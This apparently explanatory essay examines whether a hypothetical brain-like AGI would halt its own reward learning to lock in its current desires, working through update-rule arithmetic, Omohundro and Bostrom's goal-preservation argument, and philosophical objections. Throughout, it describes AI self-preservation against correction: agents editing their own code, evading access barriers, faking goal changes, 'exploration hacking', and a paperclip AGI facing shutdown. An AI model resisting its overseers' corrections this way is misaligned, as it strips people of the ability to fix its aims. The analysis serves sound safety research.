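# Whether a Brain-Like AGI Would Halt Its Own Reward Learning to Keep Its Current Values

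## How a brain-like AGI would learn what to want, and how that learning could stop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could do any intellectual work people can do, including founding a company and running it for years without human help. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical system that would reach that level by using the same kinds of learning algorithms as the human brain. Much of the discussion of how one would work goes back to Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. In his account, a brain-like AGI would start out wanting nothing in particular. It would learn what to want from built-in reward signals, much as a child comes to like some foods, games and people, and it would keep gaining and losing wants for as long as it ran.

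People have little control over how reward changes what they want. Someone devoted to a cause cannot switch off the learning that might one day make it seem dull. A brain-like AGI, being software, perhaps could. It might foresee that further reward would change what it cares about, and halt that part of its learning to preserve its current aims. This could be good if those aims included real concern for human beings, but if early learning had gotten them wrong, the mistake would become permanent. Judging either outcome requires knowing how the AGI comes to want things and which part of its learning system would have to stop.

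### Reward function, value function, world model

Byrnes published the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The third post, *Two subsystems*, divides the brain into two parts. More than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are noise early in life and become useful through experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, runs on reactions built in by the genome and also provides the rewards. On this view, a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn in broadly similar ways. They come to do different things largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while the human's rewards social standing, among many other things.

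In an AI, this division gives three parts. The reward function is code that programmers write. In *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, Byrnes describes it as the ground truth about how well or badly things are going for the agent. In people, innate drives play this role, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. The value function starts out random, and the agent learns it. It rates a thought or plan as good or bad before the agent acts, so it represents what the agent currently wants. The agent also learns the world model, which represents how things are and predicts what will happen.

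The desire to get out of debt, for instance, is learned rather than a drive, since the genome contains nothing about debt. The world model contains the concept of debt, and the value function, shaped by years of reward, makes a person want to be rid of it.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes classes brain-like AGI as a yet-to-be-invented kind of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, and "model-based" means that the agent plans with a world model. The critic is the value function, which rates what the actor proposes. Byrnes expects such a system to be more like MuZero than like the language models behind today's chatbots. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned itself.

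### How firm the theory is

This account combines a hypothesis about the brain with a second hypothesis about future engineering. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who finds the theory promising and explained it for general readers in the magazine Asterisk, calls it "far from validated in its details". He cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if special-purpose circuits had evolved there while the cortex remained a general learner. The finding fits the split between the subsystems, but it has little bearing on whether desires come from a separate value function trained by reward. Better support for that claim comes from an older finding, which Marblestone also mentions, that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely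 parallel the error signals used in reinforcement learning.

Many scientists reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of his January 2026 revisions, Byrnes counts most evolutionary psychologists as opponents of the idea, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, along with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. He lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as agreeing with him, and probably Jeff Hawkins, who has a similar two-part picture of the brain. He calls this grouping a caricature.

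The engineering forecast is even less certain. Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take more or less time. Marblestone notes that current AI systems do not learn continuously, and that many researchers doubt they need to, because a large enough language model may already store all the knowledge it requires. He concedes that if those researchers are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. What follows therefore describes what would happen if somebody built a machine of this design.

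### Learning a fact and acquiring a desire

When someone learns that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, their world model changes but their desires stay the same. The fact can still change what they do, since a person who already wanted to see the capital now knows which ticket to buy. By contrast, someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire to do it again.

Byrnes uses this pair of examples in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) to distinguish two learning algorithms that he thinks run constantly and at the same time throughout a person's life. One learns about the world from the senses and finds plans that suit the person's current desires. The other revises those desires in response to reward, using something like temporal-difference learning, a standard method that adjusts each prediction of reward toward what follows. The same process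 can also remove desires. People with depression, for example, may find that things they used to enjoy have become unpleasant, and they stop wanting to do them.

A desire update is a change in the value function caused by reward. A freeze stops some or all desire updates while the world model keeps learning. An agent under a total freeze would still learn new facts, such as a change in Uganda's capital, but it would not come to like anything new, except as a means to something it already valued. Stopping both learning algorithms would be simpler, but Byrnes rules it out because an agent that cannot keep learning how the world works cannot get anything important done.

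A freeze fixes an agent's desires, which may not show in its behaviour. Byrnes, for example, wants to visit Paris but never has. The desire exists in his brain and may one day lead him to go, but he admits that its only effect on his behaviour so far is that he wrote the sentence about it. An agent with fixed desires could likewise behave in ways nobody had seen before, because as it learned new facts, it would find new ways to get what it already wants.

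Designers might want the learning to stop because the two algorithms together bring the agent's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. Suppose the reward function counts approving feedback from humans. An agent whose desires match that function very well may discover that it can force the humans to approve. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Byrnes calls it over-sculpting when reward shapes desires too closely, and under-sculpting when it shapes them too little. Stopping the updates at some point is an obvious remedy for over-sculpting. The agent might also want to stop them, because changed desires would serve its present ones less well.

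### Present values decide, and predicted reward does not

In Byrnes's design, an agent that learns from reward need not be trying to get reward. When the agent thinks of a plan, its world model predicts the likely consequences, and its current value function rates them. That rating largely determines whether the agent goes ahead. Even if the world model correctly predicts that the plan would bring a great deal of reward, the prediction does not by itself raise the rating.

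Byrnes illustrates this with cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he feels mostly neutral when he imagines taking it. Hearsay and neuroscience papers on how cocaine binds to dopamine transporters have updated his world model but barely changed his value function. The desire-learning algorithm responds strongly to first-hand reward and hardly at all to reading, so people don't become addicted to cocaine until they use it.

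However, an agent may come to value reward itself, since its world model can contain the concept of reward, or feeling good, like any other concept. Byrnes thinks nearly all people value feeling good a little, but few value it above everything else. The more an agent valued reward itself, the more a forecast of reward would count in a plan's favour.

Otherwise, an agent can know that something would be rewarding but not want it until it has experienced it. The question of whether the agent would freeze its reward learning depends on this gap. The agent can correctly predict that an experience would be rewarding and would give it a new desire, yet turn it down because of the desires it has now. An agent that cared only about its total future reward would have no current values to protect.

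### The arithmetic of keeping a value

The simplest form of the desire update fits on one line. Let V be the value that the agent places on some activity, r the reward that the activity brings on one occasion, and α (alpha) the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves V. Then, after each occasion:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between the actual reward and the reward predicted by V. Full temporal-difference learning adds a term for the value of the next state. The short rule applies when the activity ends with its reward, so no later state counts.

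Suppose the activity is helping someone, past rewards have brought V to 0.8, and α is 0.1. The AGI then helps someone 20 more times.

Suppose first that somebody has switched the reward off, so r is 0 every time. Each update then reduces V by a tenth of its current value. V drops from 0.8 to 0.72, then to 0.648, and after 20 occasions it is 0.8 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.10. The liking for helping has nearly gone, although nothing unpleasant happened.

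If the reward stays on but becomes mildly negative, at −0.2, the gap between V and r shrinks by a tenth on each occasion. The gap starts at 1.0, so after 20 occasions V is −0.2 + 0.9²⁰, or about −0.08. V falls below zero on the sixteenth occasion, and from then on the agent is slightly averse to helping.

If α is 0, the whole added term vanishes. V stays at 0.8 after 20 occasions or 20,000, whatever the reward does.

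| Occasions | Reward set to 0, learning on | Reward at −0.2, learning on | Learning rate set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

An agent that tried to protect its values by disabling its own reward signal would erase them, because it would keep learning from a reward of zero. Where V is 0.8, a reward of zero is lower than predicted, so the update reduces V. Psychologists call this extinction. A mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will generally unlearn the link once the smell stops leading to cheese. To keep its values, the agent would have to stop the updates by setting either the learning rate or the prediction error to zero.

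A brain-like AGI would have to learn for some time before its learning is frozen. Byrnes remarks that if programmers set MuZero's reward to zero from the beginning, it would produce random outputs forever, because nothing would ever give it a direction. Setting the learning rate to zero from the beginning would do no better, because the value function starts out random and would stay that way.

A real value function would also be far messier than one number per activity. In a neural network, many desires share the same adjustable connections, so learning from one activity can shift the value of another. A partial freeze, unlike a total one, would have to deal with this problem, and the one-line rule doesn't show how hard that would be.

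### Innate reactions still count after a freeze

A learning rate of zero stops the value function from changing, but the agent's choices can still change. In Byrnes's model, innate circuitry not only trains the value function but also helps evaluate the current thought. The value function estimates how good a plan is, and the innate circuitry can override that estimate based on other information, such as pain, hunger, or a prediction that a particular taste is coming. For example, a person with bad nausea finds the idea of cake off-putting, even though they still like cake in general and will find it appealing again when the nausea passes.

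Rats avoid salt when their sodium is in balance and seek it when they are short of it. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia*, this holds even for animals in their first sodium shortage, which have had no chance to relearn what salt is worth to them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a stricter test, in which rats first tasted salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour. Later, in their first sodium shortage, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid without salt, before they had tasted any salt during the shortage.

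The rat's choice changed even though it had received no reward that could have raised V for the flavour under the update rule. Byrnes proposes that the rat's innate circuitry receives a learned forecast of salty taste and a signal of sodium shortage, which together override a poor rating from the value function. The behaviour is well documented, but this mechanism is his interpretation.

Other changes of preference do need new experience. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) compares the salt result with research on incentive learning, in which an animal in a new state changes how hard it works for a food only after tasting the food again in that state. If a brain-like AGI had both responses, freezing its reward learning would block changes that depend on re-tasting but not changes like the one in the salt experiment.

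So freezing its value function would not protect an agent's behavior from outside influence. Byrnes points out that if the reward function combines several drives by a simple weighted sum, programmers could change the weights and redirect the agent's plans at once, without any desire update. He compares this to a steering wheel, and expects that an agent with its own aims might try to take control of the weights itself.

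### Ways to limit the updates

The bluntest option is to set α to zero for every desire from some moment on. Programmers could program this to happen on a timer, or an agent able to hack its own software could do it itself. Byrnes thinks the timer is too crude, because there may never be a moment when the desires are right and reward has not yet begun to spoil them.

A cap on the size of changes lets learning continue but limits its effect, and how much it protects V depends largely on whether it applies to each update or to V itself. If no single update may move V by more than 0.01, then in the case with a reward of −0.2, the value of helping falls to 0.6 over 20 occasions instead of to −0.08. It keeps falling afterwards, so this cap only delays the change. A floor under V would limit the fall permanently, and a plan Byrnes first sketched in 2023 is closer to that. Programmers would find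 a concept such as human flourishing inside the agent's world model and edit the agent directly to make that concept very desirable. They would then patch the learning algorithm so that this desire could never fade and no other could grow to rival it. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about the plan, for reasons that concern the concept rather than the patch.

A selective stop sets the learning rate to zero in some situations, or for some desires, and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Brains appear to have mechanisms of this kind. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered version or further from it. According to Marblestone, when the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and the learned song stays as it is. In the update rule, this sets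 the bracketed term to zero instead of α, and the product is zero either way. This is evidence that a brain can turn learning on and off depending on the situation, but it is only an analogy for fixing desires, because the bird is refining a skill. Byrnes suspects that human compassion depends on a similar mechanism, which allows learning mainly when other people are physically present.

An agent with access to its own code would have subtler options. Byrnes imagines it building a button that holds each desire update after the algorithm calculates it and before it takes effect, so that the agent can inspect the change and roll it back if it disapproves. Or the agent might make a successor, perhaps a copy of itself, with different rules for updating desires. Reviewing an update would be hard, because the agent would have to work out what it was about to start wanting from a small adjustment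 to a very large set of numbers.

The last method, which Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration, leaves the code alone. In reinforcement learning, exploration means trying new actions and getting into new situations. Here the agent avoids some situations on purpose, to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He knows that he might find smoking rewarding and that the reward would give him a desire he would rather not have. The agent must understand itself well enough to foresee this effect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar, but Byrnes finds its negative connotation misleading. Whether the practice is good from the programmer's point of view depends on whether it protects desires the programmer likes or desires the programmer hoped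 to correct.

Any agent with foresight, including a person, can use avoidance, whereas the direct methods have almost no human counterpart. Avoidance is also the weakest protection, because it works only against temptations that the agent can foresee and can skip without much loss. It cannot protect a value that is eroded by the activity the agent values. In the worked example, helping people no longer produced reward, and each further act of helping lowered V. To preserve its desire to help by avoidance, the agent would have to stop helping people.

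### What a freeze might cost in ability

If desire updates were essential to intelligence, a frozen agent would fall behind its competitors and the question would be much less interesting. Byrnes says in a footnote that a freeze may make the agent less capable, depending on how it gets its work done. Learned habits need desire updates, but planning, in which the agent simulates a course of action in its world model and looks at the result, does not. He compares habits to a cache, which stores answers so that the agent doesn't have to work them out again.

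An agent under a total freeze that took up an unfamiliar trade could thus learn the facts of the trade and reason its way to good decisions. But it would not develop a practised person's quick sense of which approaches look promising and which look like a waste of time, so it would have to work that out afresh each time. For a fast machine this might be a nuisance or a serious handicap, and no experiment on a brain-like AGI can settle which. Byrnes suggests letting the desires behind this quick sense keep updating but keeping them weak, so that they never outweigh the desires that matter for safety. That would be a selective freeze, and the practical difficulty is that somebody, or the agent itself, must sort the desires into the two groups.

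Halting reward learning would harm the agent much more early on. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that a brain-like AGI would need an innate curiosity drive, a built-in reward for finding things out, to get started. He points to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which reinforcement learning programs failed at until researchers rewarded them for novelty. Later the agent no longer needs the drive. A knowledgeable agent designing a better solar cell will look for new information anyway, because it has learned that doing so tends to help. If reward learning stopped before the agent had learned this, it would lack the habit of seeking information, and its innate drive could no longer teach it that habit.

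*The technical alignment problem* adds that turning off the curiosity drive should eventually improve the agent's abilities, but that nobody knows when to do it. Developers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on systems that could by then be trying to deceive them. They would face the same difficulty in deciding when to freeze the agent's learning. If they froze it too early, the agent would be incompetent, but by the time the agent is competent, it may also understand its own learning well enough to have a view on whether that learning should continue.

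## The argument that the agent would stop its own updates

The usual argument that a capable agent would protect its aims predates the work on brain-like AGI and doesn't depend on anything about brains. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the agent wants it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the tendency to protect goals in this way "goal-content integrity".

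### The argument in five premises

An agent that can rewrite its own software has to be careful, because one change to its goals affects everything it does afterwards. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist got it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would from then on work against what it used to want. The agent can foresee this, so it has good reason to refuse the change. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to act on its present final goals (the things it wants for their own sake) in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason now to keep them.

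Neither author numbers the steps, but the argument needs at least five premises:

1. The agent has final goals about how the world will be in the future.
2. Achieving those goals depends on what the agent itself does in the future, and that will depend on the final goals it has then.
3. The agent can foresee that some event would change its final goals, and that it would then do less for its present ones.
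4. The agent chooses between plans according to its present final goals.
5. The agent can prevent the change at a cost that is small by the standard of those goals.

If all five are true, the agent has a reason to prevent the change and will do so unless another goal outweighs that reason.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain the fourth premise with a machine that wants to make paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Since it has not switched yet, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, so it will probably keep the paperclip goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strict version of the conditions, requiring that the agent be fixated purely on its utility function and intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. A mind with many competing desires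 does not meet the first condition, so the "unless" in the conclusion matters a good deal for such a mind.

Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present in an AI "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a pull on the will, like hunger. People have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. The distinction matters for a brain-like AGI because its reward function is full of drives in the ordinary sense. Even if programmers left out a drive to protect its current desires, the AGI could work out for itself that protecting them was useful.

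In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used goal-keeping and other widely useful aims to argue that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe" (quoted in J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*). Goal-keeping alone cannot support that conclusion, because an agent that really cared about people would be protecting a concern its makers wanted it to have.

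### Reward as the source of the change

Omohundro's arsonist is an outsider, but for a brain-like AGI, its own reward learning would threaten its goals. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes applies the argument to this case. He imagines a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is in the middle of a years-long disarmament project that is making steady progress. Somebody offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content, with no wish to change anything. Byrnes is sure the man would refuse, because he wants the project to succeed and losing his motivation would hurt it.

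The campaigner may accept that the drug would work, and that he would feel wonderful and never regret his choice. That forecast has little influence on him, just as Byrnes is mostly neutral about taking cocaine despite accurately forecasting its effects. The campaigner cares about whether there will be a nuclear war, and feeling wonderful would not help prevent one.

For the AGI, ordinary reward corresponds to the drug. The value function rates "stop the desire updates" as it would any other plan, but it is also the part of the agent that the updates would change. Omohundro and Bostrom did not discuss this feature. The agent therefore uses its present desires to decide whether to let them be revised, and the desires it would have afterward do not affect the decision. If the updates had run for another year, the agent might have been equally unwilling to go back to its earlier desires. The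 outcome depends heavily on which desires the agent has when it first understands the choice and can act on it.

Armstrong (2015) argues more generally in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning values already has some, and that these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Learning facts is different. Bostrom expects agents with all sorts of goals to want many kinds of information, because better information usually leads to better decisions. This difference would explain why an agent might stop updating its desires but keep updating its world model.

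Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and he questions whether the accounts in the literature can support it. The design of a brain-like AGI gives a working answer for the narrower question of what it would do, since the agent tends to carry out a plan if its value function rates the predicted results highly, whether or not the plan meets a philosophical definition of promoting a goal.

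### What the agent would want to freeze

Bostrom limits his argument to final goals. He assumes an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. For example, someone who wants to be healthy may switch from running to swimming when their knees wear out and still be just as committed to health.

A learned value function does not label which things the agent wants for their own sake and which it wants as a means to something else. After years of reward, it may rate both a healthy bank balance and a friend's happiness highly, although the agent wants the money mainly for what it can buy. The argument gives the agent no reason to protect its liking for the bank balance, which it would do better to lose if money became useless. The argument therefore supports a selective freeze, and Byrnes likewise expects that an AGI would probably want to block only certain kinds of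 desire change. To do this, the agent would first have to sort its final goals from its other desires. An agent that could not tell them apart might still choose a total freeze if it considered losing a final goal worse than keeping some outdated tastes.

The agent might also want to revise its desires before freezing them. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals before they protect them, because muddled goals waste effort. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Desires that an agent picked up piecemeal from reward could easily conflict in this way, and a freeze would preserve the conflict. Bostrom notes that people sometimes want to change their own final goals to make them more consistent. An agent with the same wish would have a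 reason to delay the freeze, or to resolve the conflicts by deliberate reasoning and then freeze the result.

### Whether it could see the change coming

The campaigner's drug is a single offer with an obvious effect, whereas desire updates are small and frequent. In the earlier example, when the reward for helping people drops to −0.2, the first update lowers the value of helping only from 0.8 to 0.7, which would hardly change what the agent does. An agent that judged each update separately might accept them all. To see a reason to stop the updates, the agent must foresee that the whole series will eventually make it stop helping.

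The third premise therefore requires the agent to have a fairly detailed understanding of its own learning. Omohundro thinks capable systems would acquire this understanding. He argues that a mistaken change to its own goals would be so damaging that nearly every self-improving system would have a strong reason to model itself carefully before altering anything. But a brain-like AGI would have been learning from reward long before it could do this, and many of its desires would already have changed without its control.

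The fifth premise can also fail. Byrnes remarks that an AGI might want to prevent some updates but be unable to. For instance, programmers could deny it access to its own code. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold for long against an intelligent machine, because it would treat them as problems to solve. He is discussing barriers to self-improvement, but his reasoning applies equally to barriers that keep an AGI from switching off its desire updates. This is a prediction, and how well it holds would depend on the barrier.

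The second premise fails if the goal no longer needs the agent's own efforts. If the campaigner had a deputy as devoted and able as himself, he could take the drug without harming the project. In the same way, an AGI might leave a frozen copy of itself in charge of its long-term aims while the original goes on learning from reward. Bostrom points out that for agents able to make exact duplicates, the survival of their goals matters a great deal, but the survival of any particular copy may matter little. This would not help programmers who hoped to correct the AGI's aims, because the copy would still pursue the old ones.

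### Agents with a reason to rewrite their goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that an agent may sometimes want to change its own final goals. Bostrom lists four factors that could lead an agent to do this.

The first factor is social signalling. If others can inspect an agent's goals, the agent may gain by having goals they like. For example, an agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain might adopt keeping its past commitments as a final goal and let others verify this. The second is that others, such as its programmers, may have preferences about the agent's goals, which the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate. The third is a goal about its own goals, such as a wish to become an agent motivated by compassion. The fourth is storage. The agent may delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. Omohundro also lists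 storage, but thinks it unlikely to matter.

Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the case he finds most interesting, which concerns threats. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals, and reveal the change to its enemies. If they believe it, they may not attack.

Miller and colleagues develop this idea at length, beginning with a story about a paperclip-making AGI whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The AGI considers promising to look after their welfare, but it sees that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It has also considered faking the change, but at its current level of intelligence, the risk of getting caught is so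 high that faking would lead to fewer paperclips.

Later, the AGI begins to worry about blackmail. A group that could credibly threaten to kill many people, or to destroy many paperclips, could force it to accept terms it would hate. It therefore gives itself an enormous aversion to ever giving in, and makes sure that potential blackmailers can tell, so that they have less reason to threaten it.

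This seems contradictory, because if behaving differently would produce more paperclips, the AGI could presumably behave that way and keep its old goal. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that might adopt an altruistic goal because its choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. He says the agent could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal. Miller and colleagues answer with an example in which a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner can read the agent's utility function, and will destroy everything the agent values unless the function changes. Acting differently wouldn't help, because the villain can see the goal itself, so the plan that best serves the old goal includes giving it up.

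They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an agent would change its own utility function. The agent must expect the change to lead to a better outcome by its old utility function. It must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change. An AGI that was one of a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. In a ruthless contest between equals, an AGI might, under certain plausible conditions, give up almost all of its original goals to survive.

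These cases limit the claim that an agent will always keep its goals, but they are much weaker evidence that a brain-like AGI would leave its reward learning on. In each case, the agent chooses a particular new goal because what it gets in return serves its old goals. Reward-driven updates, by contrast, give it whatever desires the reward function produces. An agent could make all of Bostrom's signalling changes by editing its value function directly, with the learning rate kept at zero. The bargaining cases give the AGI another reason to stop the updates. If later rewards can erode a promise it has built into its desires, the other side has little reason to rely on that promise.

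The observability condition is also harder for a brain-like AGI to meet than for the machine in the story, which rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI's desires to be stored in an inscrutable learned structure, which would make it hard for outsiders to check that the AGI had really changed.

In the story, the AGI also protects its new goals after a change, as it once protected the old ones. Once it cares about humanity, it worries that its past self may have planted a hidden mechanism to turn it back into a pure paperclip maximizer, and it devotes considerable computing resources to searching for one.

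Only the third of Bostrom's four factors, an agent's preferences about its own goals, could give it a lasting reason to keep learning from reward. If the agent wanted to become more compassionate and believed that learning from reward would make it so, it would have a reason to accept the updates based on its present goals.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a different objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental argument for goal-keeping relies only on means-rationality, since its proponents want it to apply to agents with almost any goal. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that means-rationality never requires an agent to keep a goal, because an agent that drops a goal does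 not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will no longer want to finish on the second. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button. When she doesn't paint on the second day, she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she wants. She doesn't seem to be irrational at any time.

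A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that Marian is means-irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and can see that without the button it won't be. The philosophers anticipate this as the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception where the missing means is the goal itself, because the failure then happens only after the goal has gone. The critic answers that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to what one wants, regardless of when the failure occurs. Marian wants the wall blue when she decides, and keeping that goal is a necessary means.

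The critic seems to be right if Marian wants the wall itself to be a certain way. In the discussion, Southan counts failures differently. A commenter, Petr, discussed a similar example in which Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops the goal on Monday night and declines a friend's cake on Tuesday. Petr counts the times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. Dropping the goal leads to one such time and keeping it leads to none, so on Monday she should keep it. Southan counts no failures either way: "She fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'"

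The dispute is therefore about how an agent scores its future. Another commenter wrote two of the possibilities as formulas. Let V₀ be the agent's value function at the moment of choice, Vₜ its value function at a later time t, and sₜ the state of the world at t. One kind of agent picks the plan with the highest expected total of V₀(sₜ) over all future times. Another picks the plan with the highest expected total of Vₜ(sₜ), scoring each period by the values it will have then. Southan's way of counting is a third possibility, in which the agent counts a failure to meet a goal only if it has that goal when the failure happens.

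These differ widely for the agent whose reward for helping has dropped to −0.2. Suppose it now wants people to receive help in the future, rates each act of help at 0.8, and expects 100 chances to give it. If it stops the updates, it will help 100 times. If it lets them run, it will help 16 times before its rating of help falls below zero, then decline the other 84 chances. It could also rewrite its value function to rate each occasion spent resting at 1, and never help anyone again.

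| Plan | Total by present values | Total by the values it has at the time | Failures of a goal it has at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the updates | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Let the updates run | 12.8 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Switch to wanting rest | 0 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that judges plans by its present values will stop the updates. One that judges them by its later values will switch to whatever values are easiest to satisfy, as the commenter also predicted. An agent that counts failures in Southan's way has no reason to prefer any of the three plans. The results in the formal literature on self-modification depend on which of the first two rules the agent uses.

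In Byrnes's design, the current value function rates the predicted consequences of a plan, which corresponds to the first column. Whether this makes the agent rational is a separate question. Southan says that his paper doesn't predict what an agent will do, and that keeping a goal is usually rational. He disputes the claim that dropping a goal would be irrational for every agent. When a commenter suggested that AIs might well have self-preserving preferences because humans do, Southan called this plausible. He added that this argument is narrower than Omohundro's or Bostrom's because it would not cover a totally alien mind. The narrower argument is enough here because a brain-like AGI is a specific design.

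Petr and others also objected that the timing problem applies only to extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next step is indifferent between them, but one that counts paperclips over its whole lifespan will avoid the action that changes its goal. Even planning two steps ahead is often enough for an agent to avoid it. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant and that the real disagreement is about what it is to have a goal.

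Seth Herd, another participant, had pressed him on that, suspecting that the paper imagines a goal without a desire behind it. Herd said that telling his boss he had a goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it would be closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan allows that a final goal could be "shallow", especially in a machine that has no feelings of pleasure, and that such a machine might give it up without resistance. A brain-like AGI might have no feelings either, but its desires could not be shallow in this sense, because they are the ratings it uses to choose its plans, including any plan to give up those desires.

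### Which desires protect themselves

Byrnes says the argument is mainly about consequentialist desires, which are desires about what the world will be like in the distant future. The first premise assumes that the agent has some. He thinks any AGI worth the name would have them, because an agent without them could not get much done. For example, founding a company and running it for years requires caring now about how things turn out later.

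But an agent would also have other desires. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* imagines walking to work through a passage that smells terrible. He doesn't object to wearing a mask that filters the air, even though the passage will smell as bad as before, because he is averse only to experiencing the smell. For the same reason, he would object no more to a plan to stop minding the smell than to the mask.

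An aversion of this kind does not motivate the agent to preserve it, because the agent feels it when experiencing or imagining the situation, not when thinking of a future without the aversion. By contrast, someone who considered every future walk through a foul-smelling passage bad, whether or not they noticed the smell, would see that the mask solved nothing and that they had a reason to keep caring.

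The same difference can arise in an AGI's concern for people. One AGI may want people to fare well over the next century. It will expect them to do worse if it stops caring, so it has a reason to protect that desire. Another may feel something like discomfort whenever it observes suffering. Relieving the suffering, looking away, and turning off the discomfort would all work equally well for this AGI. The two AGIs may behave identically while someone is suffering in front of them.

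A desire of the second kind may even be at risk from the agent's other desires. The commenter suggests that an AI with strong long-term goals might deliberately update its desires, through something like exposure therapy, so that its momentary aversions interfered less. An AGI that disliked misleading people, but only in the moment, might seek out situations that weakened the dislike while protecting its long-term projects from change. Omohundro similarly predicts that if programmers try to give a system a revulsion against altering its own code, the system will find a way around it, perhaps by building another program to make the changes.

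Byrnes argues that such aversions can matter in their own right. People avoid stubbing a toe because it hurts, whether or not they need the toe for a marathon. Likewise, an AGI that had often received negative reward for getting caught misleading people could come to find getting caught unpleasant in itself. He does not think this aversion would make an AGI safe, since an agent can mislead people without getting caught. The commenter grants that even a momentary aversion to misleading people would be of some use. It might be enough to make the agent's first workable plan acceptable, especially if the task is not absurdly difficult. But he expects it to fail on hard problems, where the agent searches through many plans and can find one that never triggers the aversion.

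An AGI that wants to become more virtuous, for example wiser or more compassionate, has a reason to keep that desire, because losing it would make the improvement less likely. But the same desire may also lead it to want changes in many of its other desires, including changes it cannot describe in advance. Such an agent could freeze that one desire and let reward change the rest. It would still want some assurance that reward was making it more compassionate. If it came to believe that the reward function was training it to flatter people, it would have a reason to stop the updates.

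Whether an AGI would stop its own updates depends on what kind of desires it has. Programmers who wanted its concern for people to last would need that concern to extend to the future, but they would prefer that its mistaken desires did not, so that they could correct them. They would be using the same learning process for both, and they might not know which desires were mistaken.

### How strong the default is

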